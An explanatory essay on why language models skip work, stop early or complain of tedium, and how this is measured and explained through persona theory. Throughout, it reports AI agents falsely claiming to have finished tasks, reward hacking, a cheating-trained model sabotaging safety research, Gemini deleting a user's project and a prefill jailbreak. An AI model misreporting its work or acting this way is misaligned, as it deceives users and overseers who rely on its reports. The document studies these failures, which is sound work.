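# Why language models show human-like laziness and boredom, and how to get thorough work from them

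## What it means to call a language model lazy or bored

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and increasingly does other work on a computer, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Users call a model "lazy" when it skips parts of a task, stops early or reports work that it did not do. Some models also write that a task is tedious, and people then call them "bored". Both words describe observable behavior but don't explain why it occurs.

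Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, gave Fortune an example in July 2026. A user asked Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to go through 80 files, flag the issues in each and fix what it could. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report. The user then checked and found that it had opened only 11 of them.

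The story is second-hand, with no transcript or model name, and it cannot show how often such things happen. It is still useful for defining terms because the request was explicit and the shortfall is given as a number.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Developers train a language model in two phases. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of mostly human writing. The model reads and writes all text as tokens. In *post-training*, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on example dialogues and rewarding replies that score well.

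An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a code runner. The software around the model, such as Claude Code, is the *harness*. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. When an agent needs a file, the model writes a request for it (a "tool call"), and the harness adds the file's contents to the text that the model reads next. The model can review a file only if its contents arrive this way or the user pastes them in. You can therefore check whether an agent opened a given file by looking at the log of its tool calls, without relying on its final message.

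### The behaviours, and a test for each

The neutral term for "laziness" here is *superficial engagement*. It means that a model does visibly less than a task requires when it could do more. Superficial engagement takes several forms, which do not always occur together.

*Coverage* is the share of the requested items or steps that the model carried out. In Russell's example it was 11 out of 80, or about 14%. Coverage can be measured by listing the items the request names and counting how many appear in the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) automated this count in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models collections of files to review, including a software team's backlog and the code of a billing service. A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line found nowhere else in the collection. Even by this lenient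 standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The count also misses shallow reading. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Anyone measuring coverage therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as "going through" a file.

*Premature stopping* is ending a task before meeting its stated conditions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures, writes the test as a formula, which in simplified notation is

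¬ goalMet(last output, end requirements)

An agent stops prematurely when it ends its run with a final output that doesn't meet the task's end condition. If a task calls for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence estimate, a run that ends without the estimate fails. This test only works if the request contains an end condition, as "go through each one" does and "have a look at these" does not. Premature stopping often leads to low coverage, but an agent can also work for hours and reach the last item on the list after skipping half of the others.

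*Placeholder or abbreviated output* takes the place of the full work, such as a comment reading "remaining functions go here" in a program or an outline instead of a chapter. A reader can search for such stand-ins and compare the number of parts or words delivered with the number requested. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave five items when asked for eight and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay.

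A model *hands work back* when its reply tells the user to do something the user had asked the model to do. A reader can test for this by comparing the instructions in the reply with the original request and checking whether the model had the information and tools for the step. Asking for a missing password does not count. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests how well models follow length instructions, has a similar category called "direct refusal", in which the model declines to write a long text, often saying it is too long, and typically offers other help. The benchmark has a separate label, "refusal with attempt", for replies that call the full text impractical but supply a summary or outline. Those replies belong with abbreviated output.

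A *false completion claim* is a report that presents work as done when it was not. Such claims can be identified by comparing each claim in the report with the agent's log, without guessing whether the model meant to mislead. Among the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the agent admitted the gap in 19.6%, did not mention it in 27.5%, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8%.

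Some false claims don't involve skipped work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to repair a database by adding code to create the missing tables. It told the user that the tables would now exist, but the new code threw away every command it received because each began with a comment. The agent had done real work, but it claimed a result it hadn't checked, and the claim was wrong.

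*Expressed tedium* is text in which a model describes a task as boring, repetitive or not worth the time. The test is to look for such statements in the output, including any reasoning the harness displays. They should be counted separately from missing work, because a model could remark that 80 near-identical files are monotonous and still open every one. Conversely, nothing in Nolan's account suggests that Claude Code complained about the 69 files it skipped.

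### What does not count

The definition of superficial engagement includes the condition "when the model could do more", which is the hardest part to apply. A model that cannot do a task is not being lazy about it. One way to check is to run the same task again with an instruction to be thorough. When Ma and Liu did this, GPT-4o's essay grew from 326 words to 988. They also raised the setting that controls randomness, so the increase cannot be attributed to the instruction alone, but it still shows that GPT-4o could write an essay of about the requested length. On the eight-item task, the "detailed" reply was slightly shorter than the ordinary one.

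Smyth and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point. They planted defects in the files and recorded whether each agent's report mentioned them. Reports identified a defect 83.2% of the time when the lines that revealed it had appeared in the agent's tool results, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of those lines had not. So the models could usually recognise the defects when they had read the relevant text.

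Sometimes only the model's reasoning or its log can show which of the two explanations is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 notes that early Claude models failed to pass on important information because they did not notice it, whereas newer ones increasingly notice it and leave it out anyway. In one of the company's tests, a program silently turns broken measurements into zeros before averaging them. The main failure was that a model noticed the questionable logic but still reported the resulting number, which is hard to attribute to inability. In another test, which Anthropic calls "lazy investigation", the model has to trace a value through several files, one of which contains a function that silently caps it. Claude Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did, but a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model skipped the file or misread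 it.

A model can also be unable to do a task and falsely claim to have done it. Nolan recalls OpenAI's admission in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. More effort would not have produced that change, so the failure to make it is not superficial engagement, but the claim to have made it is still false.

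In a safety refusal, the model declines a task because of its subject, however small the task is. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five review tasks in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues because its safeguards treated them as security risks. The researchers left those runs out and judged the model on the other two tasks. When it is unclear why a model declined, one can test it with the same amount of work on a different subject. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, since in some of the direct refusals in *LIFEBench*, models cite policy restrictions when the request was only for a long text. Anthropic also looks for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms because it can tell it is being tested for dangerous abilities. An unfinished task is not enough to show that a model is doing this. The company found no clear sign of it in 780 test transcripts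 from Opus 4.8.

Length limits are easier to rule out. Every model has a *context window*, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, and the interface usually caps the length of a reply. If the files do not fit, or the reply breaks off at the cap, the limit is enough to explain the unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues found that every file collection fitted in every model's window. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for Russell's 80 files. Even a hard limit would explain only the unopened files, because an agent that runs out of room can still report that it got through 11.

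Finally, a short answer may be all the task needs. If an agent has to find which of 80 files contains a certain setting, it does good work by searching them all with one command and opening only the one that matches. The work should be judged by what the user asked for, and Russell's user had asked for a check of each file.

### From GPT-4 to the agents of 2026

The complaint became widespread in late 2023, when users of ChatGPT noticed that the model behind it, GPT-4, was giving simplified answers and declining some tasks. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tested this informally and thought the complaint might be true. The trade publication CIO Dive reported his finding that GPT-4 could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work, which is handing work back in the terms above. On 8 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier"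 in a post from the ChatGPT account. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". In other posts, it added that separate training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models, and that a decline confined to some prompts is hard to detect.

One reply to OpenAI's post asked what exactly users meant by "lazier". The question was fair because the reports mixed shorter answers with refusals and unfinished code, and few included measurements. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported one of the few that existed. A developer found that answers were 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December rather than May, though others had trouble reproducing the result.

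Three years later, the measurements are much better and the behaviour persists. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The consequences have also changed. A chatbot user reads each answer and sees what is missing, but an agent may work alone for hours, and its final report is often all that anyone reads.

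These percentages are not comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives 0.18% as the share of training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. That figure covers all episodes in a shared set of training tasks, whether or not the model left anything undone, and the detector flags only clear-cut cases. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their 80.4% is the share of incomplete reviews that came with misleading reports. Their experiment is the closer match for someone about to hand an agent a large pile of files, but it is a poor guide to how often agents misreport small jobs.

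### Why keep the words

Users complain that models are "lazy", and researchers and developers have adopted the word. *LIFEBench* analyses "lazy generation strategies", and one of the behaviours Anthropic scores in its audits is "failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior". Avoiding the word would make the evidence harder to find. It is also reasonably apt, since the output resembles the work of a person who cut corners.

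"Lazy" is misleading as an explanation of a model's behaviour. A lazy person finds effort unpleasant and avoids it, and would probably do the same on the next task. A log showing that a model opened 11 files doesn't establish any of this about the model. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the number of files that the same model touched depended strongly on which review it was doing, so the behaviour isn't a steady trait of a given model. The word also suggests a single cause, but people have used it for behaviour with different causes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used it in Nolan's article for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving the task's purpose. When a developer called Claude Code lazy in an audit in April 2026, Anthropic attributed the decline to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

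Calling a model "bored" also suggests that it experiences monotony and leaves work undone because of it. Neither the presence nor the absence of complaints about tedium in the output can settle whether the model experiences anything. But researchers can measure whether such complaints go along with less work by counting the complaints and how much of the task the model completes.

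## How training on human text produces human-like habits

In pre-training, a model improves only by giving a higher probability to the token that came next in a real piece of text. People wrote most of that text, and how a text continues depends on who is writing it. For example, two people might each start a web page that is meant to have a paragraph on each of fifty towns. One writes all fifty with equal care, while the other writes eleven and then adds "the rest are much the same". A model that can tell from the first few paragraphs which kind of author wrote the page will predict what follows the eleventh better than a model that can't. Training strengthens whatever improves the prediction, so the model learns to represent an author's style, patience and care, although nobody set out to teach it these things.

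Researchers call such a set of traits a *persona*, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the characteristics, including values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the text. How carefully someone writes also depends on the situation. A meticulous programmer may post a hasty two-line sketch on a forum, and a model has to learn this variation to predict text well.

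*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models match the range of human writers. The researchers took seven models, each before post-training (a *base model*) and after it, and had both versions continue real conversations in the human's place. People's actual replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own replies. To the post-trained versions, their own text was very predictable and human text much less so. Pre-training had given the models close to the range of a population of writers, and post-training had narrowed it.

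### One shortcut makes the next more likely

Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of personas. In simplified form, the probability of the next piece of text is

P(next | context) = Σₖ P(next | k) × P(k | context)

where k runs over the possible personas. P(next | k) is the probability that persona k would write this continuation, and P(k | context) is the weight that persona k gets in light of the text so far. Their full version is an integral over everything about a speaker's state, including emotions and goals, and lets each speaker's next words depend on the context as well.

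An invented example shows what follows from the formula. A document contains a long list of entries, and only two kinds of writer could have produced it. The thorough writer, with a starting weight of 0.7, abbreviates any given entry with probability 0.02. The hurried writer, with a weight of 0.3, does so with probability 0.30. The probability that the first entry is abbreviated is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.014 + 0.090 = 0.104

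Suppose that it is. Most of that 0.104 came from the hurried writer, whose weight therefore rises to 0.090 / 0.104, or about 0.87. The probability that the second entry is abbreviated too is now

0.87 × 0.30 + 0.13 × 0.02 ≈ 0.26

Neither writer's habits have changed, so a second shortcut is two and a half times as likely as the first only because the first is evidence about which of the two is writing. Full entries lower the chance of a shortcut in the same way. After ten of them, the hurried writer's weight is below 0.02, and the chance of an abbreviation is about 0.024.

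When a model writes the list itself, its earlier entries become part of the context, so one shortcut raises the chance of more. Starting with more weight on the thorough writer reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If post-training had raised that weight to 0.99, the first abbreviation would have a probability of only 0.023, but one abbreviation would still raise the probability of the next to 0.057.

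Nobody has measured these numbers in a real model. The best-known parallel comes from attempts to get round safety training. If someone starts a model's reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model often goes on to help with a request it would otherwise have refused. The opening words make a compliant speaker more likely, and the rest of the reply continues as that speaker would.

The example also assumes that its two writers never tire, so a list that starts well becomes less likely to be abbreviated with every entry. Real people do tire, and a model that has learned from them may give abbreviations a higher probability at entry 60 than at entry 6, whoever is writing. The formula allows for both effects but doesn't determine which is larger.

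### The persona selection model

Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are base models that have been trained further, so the argument needs another step. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the fullest account of that step. It argues that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters: real people, fictional ones, and AI systems both real and imagined. In this account, post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

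They compare a model and its Assistant to an author and a character. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. A dialogue between a user and an assistant also has characters, and the model continues the Assistant's part. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2021 that a crude version of this doesn't require post-training. When they gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, it continued in the same manner.

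Marks and colleagues say the idea is not new. They credit, among others, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, both in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. Kang and colleagues draw on Andreas for the view that next-token prediction over many authors leads a model to represent the hidden state of the speaker. Janus described the base model as a "simulator" that can run many text-producing processes. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites Shanahan and colleagues for the point that text reflecting different roles and attitudes enables a model to express a range of personas. Marks and colleagues added a name for the idea, a survey of the evidence and a discussion of how far it applies.

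The LessWrong essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares a language model to a market in which rival predictors bet on the next words. By the end of pre-training, predictors that expect gibberish in reply to a request have gone broke. Those that expect "Of course!" still have money, and so do those that expect "Ugh really? I don't wanna do that!", since people write both. Post-training moves money from the predictors of reluctant replies to the predictors of willing ones. In this picture, the model could always produce reluctant replies, and post-training made them rare.

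Researchers disagree about how much of the mixture remains after post-training. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of the formula largely independent of the context, because developers want one consistent voice. *R²A* (2026) keeps the mixture for post-trained models, with the task and the instructions setting the weights, but as a description of behaviour and not as a claim about separate parts inside the model. In the worked example, if the Assistant's character were completely fixed, an early shortcut would give no new evidence about who is writing, so it would not lead to others. The character does still seem to shift somewhat, since Marks and colleagues cite work in which emotional conversations moved a model's internal state away from its usual Assistant region.

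### Human details that nobody trained for

Some evidence for the persona selection model comes from ordinary behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Models also write expressions of frustration or panic when a task goes badly. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, says, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

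The o3 case bears directly on false completion claims. Human writing usually leaves out most of the work it reports. A developer posts "I ran this on my laptop and it works", but the post doesn't include the run itself. A model trained on millions of such posts can therefore learn to write the report without doing the work. This is an inference from the training text, and no experiment cited here tests it, but it would explain why such claims sound so natural.

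A second body of evidence comes from models' internal activity, which researchers can break down into *features*, patterns that respond to particular concepts. Features found in a base model mostly continue to work in the post-trained version. When researchers artificially boost some of the features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human characters, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion as accurately as post-trained ones, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the Assistant's place among a model's other personas. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found features specific to the post-trained model, though these made up less than 1% of the total. They also warn that features left over from pre-training may simply be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the reuse of features look more common than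 it is.

### What narrow training does to the rest of a model's behaviour

The more surprising evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 registered in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

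The persona selection model explains this by what each example implies about the person who wrote it. Someone who slips security holes into code that a client asked for is probably malicious, and malicious people also say malicious things about other subjects, whereas someone who writes the same code for a class is just teaching. Anthropic found a similar effect with cheating, which is closer to superficial engagement. When Claude was trained to cheat on coding tasks, it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but not if the training prompts had explicitly asked it to cheat. If this generalises, rewarding a model for passing off unfinished work in one kind of task could make it less conscientious in others.

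Such explanations are easier to give after the fact than before. Most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly taught rather than malicious, so if the fine-tuned model had merely become sloppy, the persona selection model could have explained that equally well. Its defenders can reply that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which looks more like sabotage than haste. They can also cite a clearer case, since archaic bird names are much better evidence of a nineteenth-century author than of a modern one. Fine-tuning on those names led a model to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century and to say that the United States has 38 states.

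Later experiments support part of the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for features that fine-tuning on harmful advice had strengthened in four open models. Boosting just one of these features in an otherwise well-behaved model produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after the fine-tuning. Adjusting such features in the misaligned models cut the rate to as little as 1%.

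They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did. The format of the text therefore mattered as well as its content. By analogy, a few thousand hasty forum posts in the training text may have little effect on an assistant, while example dialogues with hasty answers could have a large effect.

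Nadaf compared two explanations. In the "inference" account, a model treats bad examples as evidence about their author, as in the persona selection model. In the "accumulation" account, training happens to change directions in the model's internal activity that also govern unrelated behaviour. Nadaf found a small set of persona-related directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

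These effects are large, but they come from one mid-sized model that had already been post-trained, so they cannot show that the directions date from pre-training. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In Nadaf's own runs with Betley's code, the "educational" version led to misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure one, so the model's written answers did not show the contrast that the inference account explains best.

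Two further studies suggest that it is too simple to say the model has become a malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad example and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports nearly always picked the misaligned description. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice picked the aligned one every time, although all three gave harmful answers. For 97% of test prompts, the model trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a new persona will be. A model could likewise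 cut corners throughout a task and still describe itself as thorough.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the share to 48%, so much of the change came from fine-tuning itself. After training on insecure code, the model's answers in the same role also became less stable.

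### A preference picked up from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to the question of dull work, which none of these experiments addressed. The researchers wrote stories in which one person helps another with either a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. In one set, details such as fingers pausing over the keys or the air seeming to thicken suggest that the helper dislikes spreadsheets, though the helper never says so and gives good advice throughout. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on 4,000 such stories, then asked it in ordinary chats which of two tasks it would rather do.

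Models trained on neutral stories chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time, compared with 16% for models trained on the "dislike" stories and 66% for those trained on stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The liking spread to other analytical work. Models trained on the "enjoy" stories chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 36% for the neutral group. The dislike barely spread, as models trained on the "dislike" stories chose logic puzzles 32% of the time.

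So a model can acquire a stated preference against a type of work from descriptions of how people look while doing it. This is about the best available evidence that an assistant could pick up human attitudes to tedious tasks from text, but it has clear limits. The researchers measured which task the model chose, not how well or how fully it did the spreadsheet. They also used thousands of stories on one theme, and when they diluted a related set of stories with ordinary pre-training text, the effect on a base model was much weaker.

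*Story Imprinting* also complicates the persona selection model. The stories say nothing about the Assistant, and a fictional office worker's dislike of spreadsheets is no evidence about what kind of character an AI is. In other experiments, the model picked up arbitrary quirks that hardly fit any recognisable type of person, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. Yet it picked them up in about 50% of conversations when the story characters were helpful, compared with 10% when they were dismissive. The researchers suggest that this is instead "pattern matching of latent states", in which whatever followed a certain internal state in the stories tends to follow a similar state in a chat after training. This requires only some resemblance between the helper in the story and the Assistant, not a choice among characters.

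### How much of the behaviour personas explain

Some model behaviour does not resemble that of any human character. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the underlying model. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, whether or not the author is trying to make them believable. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because few observations could count against it if human-like behaviour is treated as support and other behaviour as poor execution. For example, a model that opens 11 of 80 files might be playing a careless reviewer or playing a careful one badly.

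Another of their observations is hard to explain if post-training only chooses a character for the Assistant's part of the dialogue. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between two tasks, one that Claude tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. Claude continued the user's message, and in one version the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time. With the base model, each task came up about 50% of the time. Post-training had therefore caused the Assistant's preferences to affect text written as the user.

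Marks and colleagues therefore leave open how complete their account is, and set out a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth", a popular image of an alien creature behind a friendly mask. In this view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism from post-training that selects whichever persona scores best. If training rewarded user engagement, for example, a router could switch to a more engaging character whenever the user lost interest, even though no character had engagement as a goal. In the same way, a model might leave work unfinished because a brisker persona had earned more reward in training, even if none of its personas were lazy.

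*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the persona theory "explains a lot of observations" but calls it "an incomplete model of how AI behaves now, and will behave in future". The essay's main example is a model trained to reason before it answers, which may draft an answer, write "wait", draft another, and pick the best. That takes machinery for avoiding repetition, comparing drafts and deciding when to stop, and the essay says "this has nothing to do with personas". A persona might still affect which drafts appear and which one the model picks. When a model stops work too early, the part that fails is deciding when to stop.

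Marks and colleagues accept that heavier post-training could weaken their account. They had not noticed the persona view becoming a worse guide as developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

### The winter break hypothesis

The simplest imitation theory of laziness was publicly tested in December 2023, when users were complaining about GPT-4. ChatGPT receives the current date in its *system prompt*, the instructions given to a model before the user's first message. Some users suggested that the model might have learned from human text that people do less in December, and was doing less work itself as a result.

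Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested whether the date affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. He gave the model the same programming task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. According to his post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, he collected 477 replies for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, though the unit comes from a news report that CCStartup reposted. A t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, gave a probability below 0.00000023 of a gap this large arising by chance.

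DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's replies do not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The t-test assumes a normal distribution, at least in small samples. He ran the comparison himself and found no statistically significant difference. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that he also thought the gap was too small for users to notice.

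The first objection is weaker, because a t-test with 477 replies in each group is reliable for most irregular distributions. The failed repeat is a more serious objection, but it isn't conclusive either. Lynch's figures imply that replies within each month had a standard deviation of roughly 600 characters, about three times the difference between the months. A repeat would need around 140 replies per month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so a smaller one could easily miss a real effect. The same figures support Arawjo's remark about users, because a randomly chosen May reply would be longer than a randomly chosen December reply only about 59% of the time.

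A bigger weakness is that Lynch compared only two months. Even a real difference between them might have nothing to do with holidays. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date for six open models. Between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, the length of an individual answer changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Moving the date by one day switched about 4% of answers between right and wrong. These changes go in both directions and partly cancel out, so the percentages are not comparable with Lynch's 5%. But since ordinary date changes also affect answers, a test of the holiday theory has to show that December stands out from other months, not just that it differs from May.

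Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, came closer to such a test. They ran nine models on multiple-choice questions under every date in 2024 and looked for patterns in the scores. The typical correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02, which is practically none. The models' scores did not rise and fall together either. On a given date, two models were both above or both below their yearly average 51% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. GPT-5.1's scores varied by up to 4% within one week of December 2025.

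Neither study repeats Lynch's experiment. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy, which may not reveal shorter answers because a short answer can still be correct. Zahran and colleagues measured length, but in much smaller models than GPT-4 Turbo. In their tests, the month mattered most for two models from Meta, and January dates changed the output of one of them most. The year mattered more for models from Mistral and OpenAI. If models had picked up a general habit of slowing down in December from people, these results should look more alike. The hypothesis remains unproven for the model that inspired it, and there is no support for it in later ones.

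### The form of a shortcut and how often it appears

Imitation most convincingly explains what superficial work looks like. Programmers write comments such as "remaining functions go here" in tutorials and forum answers, where the reader only needs the general idea, and textbook authors leave proofs "as an exercise". When a model hands work back to the user, it uses the same wording that human experts use with people who ask them for free help. A model that describes a task as tedious also has thousands of human complaints to draw on, so we can infer little from the wording alone about what else is going on in the model.

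Training on human text does not by itself explain how often a model takes shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes failed Anthropic's "lazy investigation" test, and Opus 4.8 never did. Both were pre-trained on large amounts of human text, and human habits did not change between the two releases. GPT-4's users noticed a decline within months, and Fortune (2024) reported that by February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. When CIO Dive asked James Zou about the complaints, he compared them to the unintended changes described in a study he had co-written, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse at some tasks over time.

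In the mixture formula, pre-training supplies the writers and their habits, but two assistants with the same writers can weight them very differently. In the invented example, lowering the hurried writer's starting weight from 0.30 to 0.01 cut the chance of a first abbreviation from about 10% to about 2%. Post-training can raise or lower that weight, depending on what developers reward, so imitation does not determine it for an assistant.

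## Expressed boredom and frustration: what has been observed and measured

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. While the company was recording a coding demonstration, Claude stopped writing code, opened Google and looked through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Mezha.Media's *Anthropic teaches its AI model Claude to use a computer* (2024) quotes Anthropic's post as saying that Claude "took a break from our coding demo". Futurism's *Nature Lover* joked that a human employee who did this would have "a terminal case of being bored on the job", after first warning against treating models as people.

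The incident is weak evidence of anything like boredom, because none of these accounts quotes any reasoning from Claude about why it left the task. In another recording, Claude accidentally stopped the screen capture and lost all the footage, and Mezha.Media notes that it had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. A model that makes such mistakes could also open the wrong web page by accident. Engadget's *Anthropic is letting Claude AI control your PC* described the behaviour as "uncannily human" but also as a reminder that the best models make errors.

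*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) cites press reports from August 2025 in which Google's Gemini called itself a failure and deleted a user's entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Google said it was working on a fix. Its later safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the model using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also records signs of distress when the model's reasoning was in conflict.

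### How often models express frustration

Soligo and colleagues measured how common such language is by giving nine models tasks and rejecting every answer. Some tasks were unsolvable number puzzles, and others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more meant strongly negative language, such as "Why is my brain struggling?"

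In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of runs with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or more. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. Claude's most frustrated replies contained an occasional "ugh" or "argh", while those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were almost entirely technical.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because few people tell a model seven times in a row that it is wrong. They also don't measure expressed boredom, because the researchers pressured the models without giving them monotonous work. Most of the distress was self-criticism and did not change what the model did, but Gemini Flash told one user that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

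To find the source of the difference between model families, the researchers then cut some of Gemma's distressed replies short, paraphrased them, and had base and post-trained versions of three open models (Gemma, Qwen and OLMo) continue from there. When the cut came before any emotional language, post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model. Post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. The base models were broadly similar. This fits the mixture account in the previous section.

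A model may have a tendency that it rarely shows in tests. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of distressed replies but updated only a small part of the weights. Gemma picked up the behaviour much more readily than Qwen or OLMo. A newer Qwen model also quickly learned to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. It had shown no sign of this on the researchers' ordinary test prompts, but other researchers had already found prompts that triggered it.

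### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers can also look for emotion in a model's internal activity. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed such study, conducted at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers. A direction in the space of these numbers can correspond to a concept, and the researchers looked for what they call *emotion vectors*, which are directions that correspond to emotions.

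They began with 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who experiences that emotion, which makes about 205,000 stories in total. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for "calm", for example, is

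v(calm) = average activity in the "calm" stories − average activity across all the emotions

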